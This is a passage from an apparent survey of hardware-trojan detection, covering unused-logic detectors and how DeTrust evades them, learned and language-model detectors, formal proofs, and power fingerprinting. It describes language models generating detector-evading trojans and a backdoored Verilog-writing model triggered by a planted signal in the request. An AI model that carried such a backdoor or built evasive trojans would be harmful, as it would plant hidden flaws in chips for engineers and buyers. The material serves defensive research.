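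Their own method, unused circuit identification (UCI), compares signals instead of counting lines. It lists every pair of signals in which data can flow from one to the other, runs the test suite in simulation, and drops a pair as soon as its two signals differ. The signals in each remaining pair were equal throughout, so a plain wire between them would have passed the same tests. In the example, the output always equals the legitimate signal, so UCI flags the logic between the two.

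Hicks and colleagues tried this on the core of Leon3, the processor that King and colleagues had altered in 2008. They used three trojans. One gives a program operating-system privileges, one lets a program read and write any memory location, and one starts a hidden mode like the one from 2008. The table shows how many pairs stayed on the list as the researchers added tests, with the number belonging to the trojan in brackets.

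| Tests run so far | Privilege trojan | Memory trojan | Hidden-mode trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,046 (2) | 3,098 (54) | 3,051 (8) |
| Leon3's own test suite | 103 (1) | 110 (8) | 103 (1) |
| Plus official certification tests | 87 (1) | 94 (8) | 87 (1) |
| Plus five custom tests | 39 (1) | 46 (8) | 39 (1) |

UCI found all three trojans, but each final list also contained 38 harmless pairs. UCI started with more than 3,000 harmless pairs, so its false-positive rate was about 1.2%. Still, in two of the three cases, 38 of the 39 remaining pairs were false alarms. An engineer could review 39 pairs, though a complete chip would produce many more. Many of the false alarms were in logic that switches between ordinary programs and the operating system, perhaps because the tests covered it least. An attacker who wants extra privileges is likely to target the same logic.

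Hicks and colleagues avoided the manual review with a system called BlueChip, which removes everything UCI flags, harmless or not. If the processor later needs a removed part, software does the work another way. BlueChip stopped all three attacks, although an attempted attack with the memory trojan left the processor stuck. It slowed programs by less than 2% on average.

### Trojans that UCI clears

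The tests in the table removed harmless pairs from the list, but they also cut the memory trojan's pairs from 54 to 8. A trojan would escape UCI if harmless tests removed all of its pairs. In 2011, *Defeating UCI*, by Sturton and colleagues, showed that such trojans exist. The colleagues included Hicks and King, who had helped design UCI.

Sturton and colleagues wrote a program that searched through small circuits with two trigger inputs and one or two ordinary inputs. It kept a circuit if the trigger inputs changed its behavior only when both were 1, and if UCI would flag nothing even after tests had covered every other combination of inputs. The search found 2,317 such circuits. They compute 75 different functions, out of at most 256 with this trigger behavior, so an attacker has many to choose from. The researchers used one of the circuits to build a working trojan in Leon3 that gives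 an ordinary program operating-system privileges, and UCI did not flag it.

More thorough testing can make UCI less likely to find a trojan. Suppose a harmless input would make the two signals in a suspicious pair differ. UCI flags the pair until an engineer adds that input to the test suite, then clears the pair. Each added test might also activate the trojan, but the chance is practically zero if the trigger is long.

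Sturton and colleagues considered several repairs to UCI, such as breaking the design down into simpler gates before the analysis or looking for logic that a single gate could replace, but they found circuits that evaded every one. They argue that UCI's underlying problem is that it uses the test suite as its only definition of correct behaviour, and no practical test suite covers everything. They ask anyone who builds a new detector to say which class of trojans it covers and why that class is sufficient.

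### Inputs that hardly matter

Two tools from 2013, FANCI and VeriTrust, examine a circuit's inputs instead of comparing pairs of signals. *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) illustrates both with one small circuit. Its output should be 1 only when the data inputs d₁ and d₂ are both 1. A trojan adds trigger inputs t₁ and t₂, and when both are 1, the output equals d₂ instead. The table gives the output for all 16 input combinations, with the trojan's one wrong answer in bold.

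| t₁t₂ | d₁d₂ = 00 | d₁d₂ = 01 | d₁d₂ = 10 | d₁d₂ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |

FANCI came from Columbia University, and its name stands for "functional analysis for nearly-unused circuit identification". Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (2014), explain that it measures how often an input affects an output. This measure is the control value:

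CV = (input combinations at which flipping the input changes the output) / (all input combinations)

Flipping t₁ changes the output only when t₂ is 1, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 1. Two of the 16 combinations meet that condition, one with t₁ at 0 and one with t₁ at 1, so the control value of t₁ is 2/16, or 0.125. The value for t₂ is the same. By contrast, d₁ affects the output in 6 combinations (0.375) and d₂ in 10 (0.625).

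The gap widens quickly as the trigger gets longer. With k trigger inputs in this circuit, each input has a control value of 2^−(k+1). That value falls below 0.001 at nine inputs and is about 3 in 10²⁰ at 64.

FANCI estimates these values for every wire in the design, using a sample of input combinations because the full table would be too large. It then combines the values for each wire, for example by taking their mean, and flags the wire if the result is below a threshold. Checking internal wires is important because influential data inputs can raise the mean at the final output and hide the trigger, whereas the wire that carries the trigger's own result depends only on trigger inputs.

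FANCI doesn't use test results, so a buyer can run it without trusting whoever wrote the tests. But an attacker can also run it to check a trojan's scores before delivering the design.

*VeriTrust*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, does use the tests. It records which input combinations they covered and treats the output for all others as a don't care. Suppose the tests covered the first three rows of the table but not the fourth. Those three rows are identical, so t₁ and t₂ make no difference in any tested case, and VeriTrust flags both as possible trigger inputs. Rearranging gates often defeats UCI, but it isn't enough to defeat VeriTrust, because the rearranged circuit has the same table.

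Zhang and colleagues put 33 trojans from Trust-Hub and earlier papers into a system built around OpenRISC, an open-source processor, and ran 17 tests. VeriTrust found all 33, while UCI missed several, including four of the nine in the netlist. VeriTrust's final list of suspect signals was shorter than UCI's but of the same order of magnitude, so an engineer would still have had to review many harmless ones. The analysis made the simulation about 35% slower.

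Zhang and colleagues say VeriTrust is guaranteed to find a trojan that leaves the circuit's normal function intact and has its own trigger inputs. They exclude trojans that corrupt the normal function, arguing that extensive simulation would probably catch them as bugs. This is too optimistic, because an adder that gives the wrong sum for one secret pair of 32-bit numbers needs no extra inputs, and random tests would almost certainly miss it. FANCI might do better, because such an adder probably contains logic that compares its 64 input bits with the secret pair.

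### A contest against FANCI

Most detectors are tested only on trojans that already exist or that the detector's own designers made. FANCI had a harder test in the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, where research groups from several continents built trojans specifically to evade it and could hide them in any design. The Columbia team had about three days to analyse the entries, and spent roughly an hour per design following up FANCI's results by hand.

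FANCI caught every trojan that the organisers classed as stealthy. One waited for a 66-bit code, and its 66-input AND gate was easy to spot. FANCI caught only a few of the frequently active trojans, missing, for example, one that acted whenever the circuit was reset. Waksman and colleagues had expected this, since FANCI looks only for logic that rarely has an effect, and they recommend ordinary testing to catch the rest.

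The combination works well if a frequently active trojan causes errors that a test can recognise. But Fern's trojans, which hide in unspecified behaviour, can act often without failing any test, so they could get past both methods.

Waksman and colleagues don't report how many harmless wires FANCI flagged in the contest, so its detection rate is hard to judge. FANCI also couldn't finish the largest designs in the time available. It had particular trouble with one trojan that was frequently active and heavily pipelined, meaning that many registers split up its logic. Anyone looking at the netlist could see that something was wrong, but the payload was hard to find.

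### A trojan designed around the detectors

FANCI and VeriTrust normally analyse only the logic between one set of registers and the next. DeTrust, which Zhang and Xu worked on a year after VeriTrust, exploits this limit. It spreads a trigger over several such stages and mixes it with the circuit's ordinary logic, so no single stage contains an input that looks unimportant.

Zhang and colleagues put one of these trojans into each of five designs. The trojans' wires scored around 0.1 on FANCI's measure, about 100 times the recommended threshold of 0.001, so FANCI flagged none of them. Zhang and colleagues then raised the threshold until FANCI flagged the trojans. The last column of the table shows the share of harmless wires it flagged at that setting.

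| Design | Gates in the design | Gates in the trojan | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| s15850, a small benchmark circuit | 10,369 | 148 | 34.8% |
| s38584, a benchmark circuit | 21,066 | 148 | 30.8% |
| s38417, a benchmark circuit | 24,370 | 148 | 34.2% |
| wb_conmax, which connects parts of a chip | 75,352 | 178 | 40.1% |
| OpenRISC processor | 143,172 | 184 | 44.1% |

At these rates, FANCI flags the trojan, but engineers would have to inspect about a third or more of the design to confirm it.

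UCI and VeriTrust did no better. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt ten known trojans in the same way, using five of OpenRISC's 17 tests to design them and the other 12 to check the result. None of the 12 tests activated a trojan, and neither tool flagged any of the ten after all 12 had run. With fewer than four tests, the tools caught some of the trojans, but only because they also flagged far more of the harmless logic.

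UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust all assume that a trojan's logic looks unused. Legitimate designs often contain logic that looks unused too, such as circuits for errors and other rare events, and this produces false alarms. Each tool measures a property that tends to accompany malicious logic, such as a low control value, so an attacker who knows the measure can keep revising the trojan until it scores like ordinary logic. This is easiest with FANCI, because it gives the attacker the same score as the buyer. With UCI and VeriTrust, the attacker also has to guess what the tests will do, although five sample tests were enough for DeTrust.

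Other detectors rely on the same assumption. Some look for signals that almost never switch, so Hu and colleagues designed their don't-care trojans to keep every signal switching often. However, synthesis can simplify such a trojan and leave a signal that never changes, which makes the trojan easier to spot. For analog circuits, *DAWN* (Chaudhuri et al., 2024) treats the points that respond least to input changes as likely places for a trojan.

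### What better tools would cost

The obvious fix is to extend the analysis across registers. Waksman and colleagues suggest treating a register as a wire, so that adding registers no longer hides anything. Zhang and colleagues calculate that in one of their examples, this would bring the control value of each trigger input back down to about 1 in 2⁶³, far below any sensible threshold.

The defender doesn't know how many stages the attacker used. Each extra stage analyzed adds inputs, and each input doubles the size of the truth table. Loops in the circuit, where a register's output eventually feeds back into its input, complicate the analysis further. In the worst case, the analysis is as hard as checking every state the chip can be in. Analyzing more stages also produces more false alarms, since an ordinary input may barely affect an output several clock cycles later.

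Zhang and colleagues recommend concentrating on the most important parts of a chip, such as the encryption unit. Engineers would first trace which circuits can influence that unit, then apply the extended tools only to those circuits. This leaves fewer circuits to check, but someone has to decide which parts matter, and a trojan could be in a circuit that isn't checked.

These tools make an attacker's job harder. They catch a crude 64-bit comparison, so the attacker has to understand the surrounding logic well enough to make the trojan blend in. But blending in need not take much extra circuitry. DeTrust's version of the privilege trojan added about 80 lines of code, and the trojans in the table had fewer than 200 gates each. A buyer should probably run the tools anyway, because they catch careless attackers at a moderate cost. If they find nothing, the buyer has learned little about whether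 a skilled attacker was involved.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Machine learning can look for trojans without a measure chosen in advance. Researchers train a program on designs labelled as clean or altered, and it learns which features separate the two. A graph neural network suits circuits because it works with points and the connections between them. It describes each gate or signal by a list of numbers, repeatedly updates each list using those of its neighbours, and uses the result to classify a single signal or the whole design. GNN4TJ, a 2021 detector that *CITADEL* (2026) cites, applies this technique to RTL.

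The accuracy of a learned detector depends heavily on its training examples. Trust-Hub has only 106 trojans, and many share the same host circuits. The 20 Trust-Hub trojans in RTL that Zhang and colleagues used for VeriTrust came from just three designs. If researchers split such a collection at random, the test set may contain trojans very similar to those in the training set, and the detector could score well by recognising the host circuit or the author's coding style. A fairer test would hold back entire host designs and entire kinds of trigger. Krieg found that only three of 83 Trust-Hub designs were effective trojans, so a detector trained on the collection may also learn the wrong features from broken examples.

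Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms if trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of blocks that contain trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one purchased block in 1,000 contains a trojan, the detector will flag about 51 blocks in every 1,000, and only about one of those will contain a trojan. Someone would have to examine all 51 without knowing why the detector flagged them.

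An attacker can also target the detector itself. An attacker who has a copy of the detector, or can submit designs and see the verdicts, can use a program to alter a trojan in many small ways until the verdict changes. In principle, this is the approach that defeated FANCI, except that a program can do the trial and error. AttackGNN, which *TrojanGYM* (2026) cites, attacks graph networks used in hardware security to expose their weaknesses.

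### Language models that look for trojans

A large language model could compare a piece of RTL with its purpose. Sending a key to a status light is suspicious whether it happens once a year or on every clock tick, so a model that understood the code could detect the trojan even if its logic didn't look unused. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025), a survey, describes work on using these models to insert and detect trojans. It lists as obstacles the shortage of example trojans and the limited amount of code a model could process at once.

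*TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how well existing models detect trojans in RTL and locate them in the code. Location matters because an engineer who is told only that a 10,000-line design contains a trojan still has to find it. Trust-Hub's trojans are public, so a model may have seen them, or descriptions of them, during training. It might also react to a telltale signal name or comment instead of the logic. One useful check is to rewrite the code so that it looks different but does the same thing, and see whether the model still finds the trojan. Another is to test the model on many clean designs, because a model that flags every design would have a perfect detection rate.

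VeriChat, an assistant from the University of Florida, answers questions about chip security and runs verification tools on designs that users upload. The news site Help Net Security reported on it in July 2026, and OffSeq, a site that passed on the story, cautioned that the assistant's effectiveness against new kinds of attack was unproven. *VeriChat* (2026) compares the assistant's answers with those of ChatGPT-5 in several case studies and rates VeriChat's as more structured and better supported by evidence. The comparison doesn't measure how many trojans the assistant finds.

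The evidence that VeriChat can help find trojans is a single case study. A user who knows nothing about an outside supplier's AES component questions VeriChat about it and uncovers a trojan that leaks the key through a status light. The trojan activates after three particular bytes in a row. It is fairly easy to find, because random bytes would produce that sequence about once in 16.8 million attempts and the three bytes are in plain view in the RTL. The case shows that VeriChat can guide a beginner through an investigation, but one altered design can't establish a detection rate, and measuring a false-positive rate would also require clean designs.

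### Language models that write trojans

Language models can also produce trojans. *Unleashing GHOST* (2024) uses them to design trojans automatically, and CITADEL guides the models with a public catalogue of known hardware and software weaknesses. *NETLAM* (2026) aims to go beyond the trojans in Trust-Hub by having a model create new ones.

More varied examples of trojans would help defenders, who have relied on the same small collection for years, and would make it harder for a detector to succeed by memorising familiar designs. But a model that writes trojans could also help an attacker who lacks the skill to build one. TrojanGYM also tests the model's trojans against a detector, so that the model can adapt them to the detector's response. If this works well, evading a published detector will no longer take months of expert effort.

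Contests have begun to test AI models as attackers. SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge*, held at a chip-design conference in July 2026, tested whether AI systems working on their own could break a chip's security before manufacturing.

A designer could also introduce a trojan without knowing it. Many engineers now use language models to write Verilog, one of the main languages for RTL. An attacker could tamper with a model's training so that it behaves normally until a request contains something the attacker chose in advance, and then writes a vulnerable design. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this threat. The signal in the request is separate from any trigger in the resulting chip. It can look like an ordinary part of a design specification, so the engineer who types it has no reason to be suspicious.

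Some existing defences require access to the model's training data, which a company using someone else's model rarely has. Others look for the attacker's signal in the request, but often miss it when it fits naturally into the text. Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore propose a defence that works while the model generates the code.

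## What can a formal proof rule out?

Tests and detectors can only make it less likely that a trojan is present. A formal proof could do more, because a digital chip is finite. A chip with n memory elements has at most 2ⁿ states, and only a finite number of inputs can arrive at each clock tick. If a reference model defines the right output in every situation, a computer can in principle prove that the design always matches it. That proof would rule out any extra digital behaviour that could be a trojan.

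One way to do this is to run the design and the reference side by side from reset, with the same inputs, and list every pair of states they can reach together. For each pair, the computer tries every input, compares the outputs and adds any new pairs to the list. The list must eventually stop growing, because there are at most 2^(n+m) pairs if the reference has m memory elements. The two are equivalent if, for every pair (s, r) on the list and every input x,

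out_design(s, x) = out_reference(r, x)

Suppose the reference design is a single memory bit that flips at every tick and appears at the output. A trojan adds a 3-bit counter that starts at 0 and inverts the output when the counter reaches 7. A six-tick test misses the trojan, but a proof that checks every reachable pair of states, one from each design, finds it at the eighth pair, where the counter is at 7 and the outputs differ. A completed proof would also catch a trojan triggered by a longer counter or a secret 64-bit value, which almost any test would miss.

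Hallman, Landoll and colleagues accept in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* that comparing RTL with an independent, trusted and complete model can prove that the RTL contains no functional trojans. The logic is sound, but it protects a finished chip only if such a model is available, a computer can complete the proof, and the silicon matches the design file.

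### Finding a complete reference

Hallman and colleagues, most of whom worked for the verification company OneSpin, say that suitable models are generally unavailable and can be too expensive to develop. They mention RISC-V processors as an exception. RISC-V, an open instruction set, defines what each instruction must do, so it can serve as a reference for many processors.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) shows how far formal verification can go. Microsoft's open-source CHERIoT-Ibex is a small RISC-V processor with CHERI, a scheme that attaches limits to each memory address a program uses. The researchers used commercial tools to compare its RTL with Microsoft's full formal specification. They set out to prove that, from the same initial state, the processor always exchanges the same stream of data with memory as the specification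 requires. This is a strong requirement, but it doesn't cover power consumption, for example. The researchers themselves warn against claiming that any such exercise establishes the absolute "correctness" of a deployed processor.

*VeriCHERI* (2024) points out that proving the instruction set secure isn't enough, because the hardware may not implement the instruction set faithfully. Companies carry out "complete" formal verification of processors at the RTL stage, but it is still too expensive for many vendors.

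The reference model must also be free of trojans. If a dishonest supplier provides both the RTL and the model, both can contain the same trojan. A public instruction set is safer because many people read it and its authors usually don't work for the supplier. An in-house model derived from the suspect RTL offers little protection.

Completeness is harder because high-level models leave out details by design, and a trojan can hide in whatever the model leaves undefined. Sisejkovic and colleagues add that current equivalence checkers can't process some high-level descriptions.

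Engineers can build a reference from a list of properties instead of a separate model. The list is complete if it determines every output. Let P(x, y) mean that the output sequence y satisfies every property for the input sequence x. Completeness then requires

P(x, y₁) ∧ P(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

The rule for the queue that Fern and Cheng altered fails this test because it covers the output only during a read. Adding "otherwise, the output keeps its last value" to the rule rules out the trojan.

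Without a reference, a buyer can still scan the RTL for suspicious patterns, and Hallman and colleagues built a tool for this that uses some formal analysis. They ran it on 90 designs, many containing trojans, with roughly 100 to 100,000 memory elements each. It missed the trojans in ten designs. Engineers from the Aerospace Corporation, a partner in the study, had inserted nine trojans into three realistic designs, and the published results show that the tool found only one. Most of its misses therefore came from trojans that OneSpin hadn't chosen. Hallman and colleagues state that a clean report from the tool doesn't prove a design is trojan-free.

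### Proving that a secret stays inside

A buyer who can't define everything a chip should do may still be able to say what it must never reveal. Suppose two copies of a chip receive the same public inputs p but hold different secrets, s₁ and s₂. If no secret information reaches the public outputs, the copies must look identical from outside:

out(p, s₁) = out(p, s₂) for all p, s₁ and s₂

Non-interference means that a secret, such as an encryption key, cannot affect a given output. For example, a status light should show only whether an encryption unit is busy. A trojan could make it show "busy XOR (trigger AND key bit)" instead. The light behaves correctly while the trigger is 0, but when the trigger is 1, changing the key bit changes the light. A solver searching for a violation therefore returns an example that includes the trigger's condition.

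Information-flow tracking is a cheaper approximation. It gives each signal a label, which is 1 if a secret might influence the signal. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and labels Lₐ and L_b, the output's label is

L_out = (a ∧ L_b) ∨ (b ∧ Lₐ) ∨ (Lₐ ∧ L_b)

If a is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever b is, so the label doesn't spread. The approximation can cause false alarms. For example, a secret bit XORed with itself always gives 0, but simple tracking still labels the result as secret.

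These proofs can catch some trojans that hide in unspecified behaviour. For example, a rule that the key must never reach a particular output would expose Fern's elliptic-curve trojan. But engineers often have to exempt outputs that must depend on the key, such as encrypted data. A trojan could then send out the key itself in place of the encrypted message. Catching this takes a separate check that the circuit computes AES correctly.

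In *Design for Assurance*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) judge information-flow proofs effective against trojans that leak secrets or overwrite critical memory, but weaker against denial of service. A chip that shuts down on command does so whatever key it holds, so the shutdown reveals nothing about the key. Their assessment is qualitative, and they stress that the result depends heavily on the properties engineers write. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* adds that these methods target particular payloads and can't detect leaks through physical effects such as power consumption.

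Recent work has tried to reduce the effort of writing properties. *VeriCHERI* checks memory isolation with only four properties and needs no formal model of the instruction set. *Translating Common Security Assertions Across Processor Designs* (2025) reuses assertions from one RISC-V processor on another. The translated assertions detected all the AI-generated trojans in the experiment when the simulation activated them, but this does not prove that no other trojans exist.

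### Designs that come with a proof

A supplier knows a design better than the buyer does, so it makes sense for the supplier to write the proof. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) explains that proof-carrying hardware adapts an idea from software. The buyer states the required properties, the supplier delivers a design with a proof, and the buyer's software checks the proof against the design.

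Checking can be much easier than finding the proof. Suppose a circuit counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and then returns to 0, and the buyer wants proof that it never reaches 5. The supplier provides the fact "the count is always even". The buyer needs to check only three things:

- The count is even after reset.
- If the count is even now, it will be even at the next tick.
- An even count is never 5.

Each of these checks involves at most one tick, but together they cover all future time. In a real design, the hard part is finding a fact to take the place of "the count is always even". *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (2014) searches automatically for proofs about circuits with memory, and reports that checking a proof was significantly faster than finding it. A dishonest supplier gains nothing by altering the proof, because a false proof fails the check.

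Other researchers use Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Unlocking Hardware Security Assurance* (2023) describes VeriCoq, which automatically translates RTL into Coq so that a supplier can prove security properties there. All these approaches leave the buyer to decide what the supplier must prove. If the buyer asks only for proof that the arithmetic is correct, a supplier can give a valid proof for a design that also leaks a key.

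### The state explosion

Every extra memory element doubles the number of possible states. A block with 100,000 memory elements has up to 2^100,000 states, a number with more than 30,000 digits, so no computer can list them all.

Modern tools describe many states at once with a logical formula. In bounded model checking, the software copies the circuit's logic for each clock tick and joins the copies in a chain. A solver then looks for any series of inputs that violates a property within that number of ticks. The formula grows with every tick. *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification* (Ganesan and Nuthakki, 2019) cites an earlier experiment on a large chip with several processor cores, in which the software covered only about 30 ticks in 24 hours. At a billion ticks a second, that is 30 billionths of a second of operation. A search that short would miss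 a trojan that waits for 256 particular instructions.

*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* also names scale as a main weakness of formal verification on industrial blocks, along with the effort of writing and maintaining the properties. A failed proof may not show which gates are responsible, so engineers might have to search a large part of the circuit by hand.

### Letting the solver choose where to start

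A solver can be allowed to start from any state, not just reset. It can then pick one in which a trojan's counter is one tick from its limit, so a 128-bit counter protects the trojan from detection no better than a 4-bit one.

The drawback is that the solver may start from a state the real chip can never enter. Ganesan and Nuthakki give the example of a memory that stores a check bit with each word. A solver could start with a word and a check bit that don't match, then report an error that could never occur. Engineers normally have to write rules to exclude such states.

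Ganesan and Nuthakki found a way to avoid this work for processors, using a technique called Symbolic QED (QED stands for "quick error detection"). They divide the processor's registers into two matching halves that start with the same values. Every instruction runs twice, once in each half, though other instructions can come in between. Once both halves have completed the same number of instructions, each original register Rₐ must equal its duplicate Rₐ′:

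ready ⇒ (R₁ = R₁′) ∧ (R₂ = R₂′) ∧ … ∧ (R_N = R_N′)

Suppose both copies of a register hold 0 and the program adds 2 to each. If a trojan activates between the two additions and cancels the second, the registers hold 2 and 0. The solver detects the difference without being given the correct answer. Ganesan and Nuthakki also proved that, under stated assumptions about how a correct processor behaves, their restrictions on the starting state prevent false alarms.

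They inserted trojans of types described in more than 140 papers into two open-source RISC-V processors: V-scale, a simple processor for small devices, and RIDECORE, which can have up to 64 instructions in progress at once.

| Processor | Trojans inserted | Found from a fixed starting state | Found when the solver chose the state | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-scale | 156 | 15% | 100% | 11 seconds | 313 seconds |
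| RIDECORE | 195 | 9% | 100% | 20 minutes | 121 minutes |

The researchers created these trojans themselves, but the method also found five previously unknown bugs, three in RIDECORE and two in V-scale. The processors' designers confirmed them.

In a harder experiment, Ganesan and Nuthakki put 1,800 bugs into RIDECORE, one at a time. Each bug appeared only when 128 randomly chosen memory elements held particular values. The solver found 1,763 of them. It ran out of time on the other 37 because they took eight ticks to show up, and the solver could analyse only seven ticks within 24 hours.

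Symbolic QED also misses some trojans regardless of computing power. If one instruction always gives the same wrong answer for the same data, both halves of the processor contain it and the comparison passes. An adder that gives the wrong sum for one secret pair of numbers would therefore go undetected. Ganesan and Nuthakki leave such errors to other methods, like checking each instruction against its definition. Symbolic QED also checks only for changes visible to software in registers or memory, so it wouldn't detect a key leaking through an unused pin.

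### Comparing a design with itself

*A Golden-Free Formal Method*, by Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, applies a similar idea to accelerators, which are circuits that do one specialised job such as encryption. The method compares two copies of the same design that receive the same inputs from some point on but may have had different histories before it. In many accelerators, each result depends only on the current input, so the copies should soon agree. If a trojan's trigger has already occurred in one copy but not in the other, their results will differ.

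The software first checks the signals that the inputs can affect within one tick, then those that these signals affect at the next tick, and so on. Each step is a small proof about a single tick:

signals at step k agree ⇒ signals at step k + 1 agree

A final check lists any signals that the inputs never reach, since a trojan driven only by a timer could be there.

The method caught all 28 Trust-Hub trojans tested, 25 in AES circuits and three in circuits for RSA, another encryption method. Each proof took one to three seconds. The method raised no false alarms on the trojan-free AES circuits and two on the trojan-free RSA circuits. It also caught trojans that leak through power consumption, because their RTL contains extra registers that drive the leak. It can't catch a foundry trojan that leaves the RTL unchanged.

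The score is less impressive as a measure of danger, because the solver can start with a trigger already active. It would flag a trojan whose trigger could never fire, and Krieg found that many Trust-Hub trojans don't work. But for a buyer, flagging malicious logic is hardly a mistake, even if that logic can't do any harm.

The method doesn't cover trojans whose triggers have no memory, so Duque Antón and colleagues left out three Trust-Hub designs. If a trigger compares the current message with one secret 128-bit value, both copies receive that message at the same time and misbehave in the same way. The guarantee therefore misses one of the simplest kinds of trigger, even though it covers very long sequences. The method also suits only circuits whose results don't depend on earlier inputs, so it doesn't suit ordinary processors. However, Duque Antón and colleagues tried it on a serial-port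 controller, and it found the trojan after they had dealt with three false alarms.

### Exponential time and the 2026 refutation

Many of these proofs work by solving a problem called satisfiability, or SAT. To compare two circuits without memory, software writes a formula that is true when their outputs differ, and a solver looks for inputs that make it true. If there are none, the circuits are equivalent. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition has three alternatives, such as "a is 1, or b is 0, or c is 1". Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps.

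Computer scientists long had a reason to think that no method could do fundamentally better. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 stated that for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

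(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

for n variables and m conditions. The O notation hides constant factors. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it falls below cn for any fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, and both companies produced versions for the proof checker Lean. It is therefore no longer correct to argue that verification must take exponential time because 3-SAT does.

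The result makes no difference to verification tools in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound beats trying every combination only for formulas with at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, which no computer could store. Existing solvers rely on conflict-driven clause learning, which uses each dead end to avoid similar ones. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method in practice.

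The larger question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, known as P versus NP, is still open. If the answer is yes, 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n³, though it could still be too slow to use. Even such an algorithm might not make every hardware proof easy. A circuit with a 55-bit counter can run for 2⁵⁵ ticks before it misbehaves, so a formula with a separate copy of the logic for each tick would be too long to write out. Proofs over unlimited time belong to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe is harder than SAT.

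### What an instant prover would still miss

If a solver could answer any question about a design in one second, engineers could verify whole chips instead of small processors. Untested behaviour in the design files would stop being a problem wherever they had a complete specification.

Even with a faster solver, unspecified behaviour would remain a problem. Where the RTL allows any value on an output, a circuit that puts the secret key there still matches the RTL.

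Speed doesn't help with unmodelled behaviour either, such as the charge on A2's capacitor. Engineers could add the capacitor to the model, but its voltage can take a continuous range of values, so the argument that the chip has finitely many states no longer applies directly.

The proof also applies to a design file, not to the manufactured chip the customer receives. Sisejkovic and colleagues point out that a formal description of a finished chip exists only if somebody reverse-engineers the chip. To prove that every device is free of trojans, engineers would have to reverse-engineer each one without damaging it. They estimate that research into complete, automatic and error-free reverse engineering would take 75 person-years, and research into equivalence checking from the high-level description to the finished device another 40. They describe both as long-term, high-risk projects.

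## Can measuring or imaging the finished chip show that nothing was changed?

A proof about the design file can't show what the foundry did, so the customer has to examine the chips. The customer can measure how much power they draw or how fast their signals travel, or photograph their circuits and compare the pictures with the layout. Neither approach has to activate the trojan, so a longer trigger no longer protects the attacker and may even make the trojan easier to find.

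### Power fingerprints

A trojan's gates draw some power even while the trojan waits for its trigger. In 2007, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed using this extra power to detect trojans. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe the procedure in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*. Testers apply the same random inputs to several chips and record how much power each one draws over time. They then take a few of the chips apart to confirm that these contain no trojan. The recordings from these chips become the fingerprint of a clean chip, and testers suspect any other chip whose recording differs.

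Each recording is the sum of four parts:

measured power = intended circuit + measurement noise + manufacturing variation + trojan

The intended circuit contributes the same amount to the measurement in every clean chip. Noise changes from one measurement to the next, so testers can reduce it by averaging. Averaging 10,000 measurements makes the noise about 100 times smaller. Averaging doesn't help with manufacturing variation, because a chip whose transistors came out slightly leaky draws extra power every time.

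Suppose clean chips draw 100 milliwatts on average, and most draw between 96 and 104. A trojan that adds 10 milliwatts will stand out, but one that adds 0.1 might raise a chip's consumption from 98.7 to 98.8, which is within the normal range. A2's trigger adds less than 0.01% to the power of an idle chip.

Agrawal and colleagues used a more refined comparison. Clean chips tend to differ from one another in typical ways, so a statistical technique can model these differences and detect anything they don't explain. The team simulated RSA encryption circuits with trojans ranging from 1.4% down to 0.01% of the circuit's size. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, Jin and Makris judge the method useful when the trojan is fairly large and variation between chips is low, but say it could miss small trojans. They were proposing a rival method, but Tehranipoor and Koushanfar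 agree that variation hides very small trojans.

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe several ways to make a small trojan easier to notice. Power enters a chip at many points, and testers can measure the current at each one separately. If there are nine points and a trojan draws its power through one of them, its share of that measurement is about nine times its share of the total. Testers can also choose inputs that keep most of the chip idle while one region is highly active. Designers can add memory elements that make rarely changing signals change more often. In one small example, this cut the average time between changes at a trojan's gate from about 256 clock cycles to 30.

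Another method adds up the electric charge that a chip draws over many test patterns, so that a small excess can grow until the equipment detects it. Testers flag the chip when

Q_chip(n) − Q_clean(n) > Q_min

Here Q(n) is the total charge after n patterns, and Q_min is the smallest difference the equipment can measure. Q_clean comes from the worst-case clean chip to allow for variation. If a trojan adds less charge than the gap between an ordinary chip and that worst case, the total will never cross the threshold, however many patterns the testers apply.

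### The need for a golden chip

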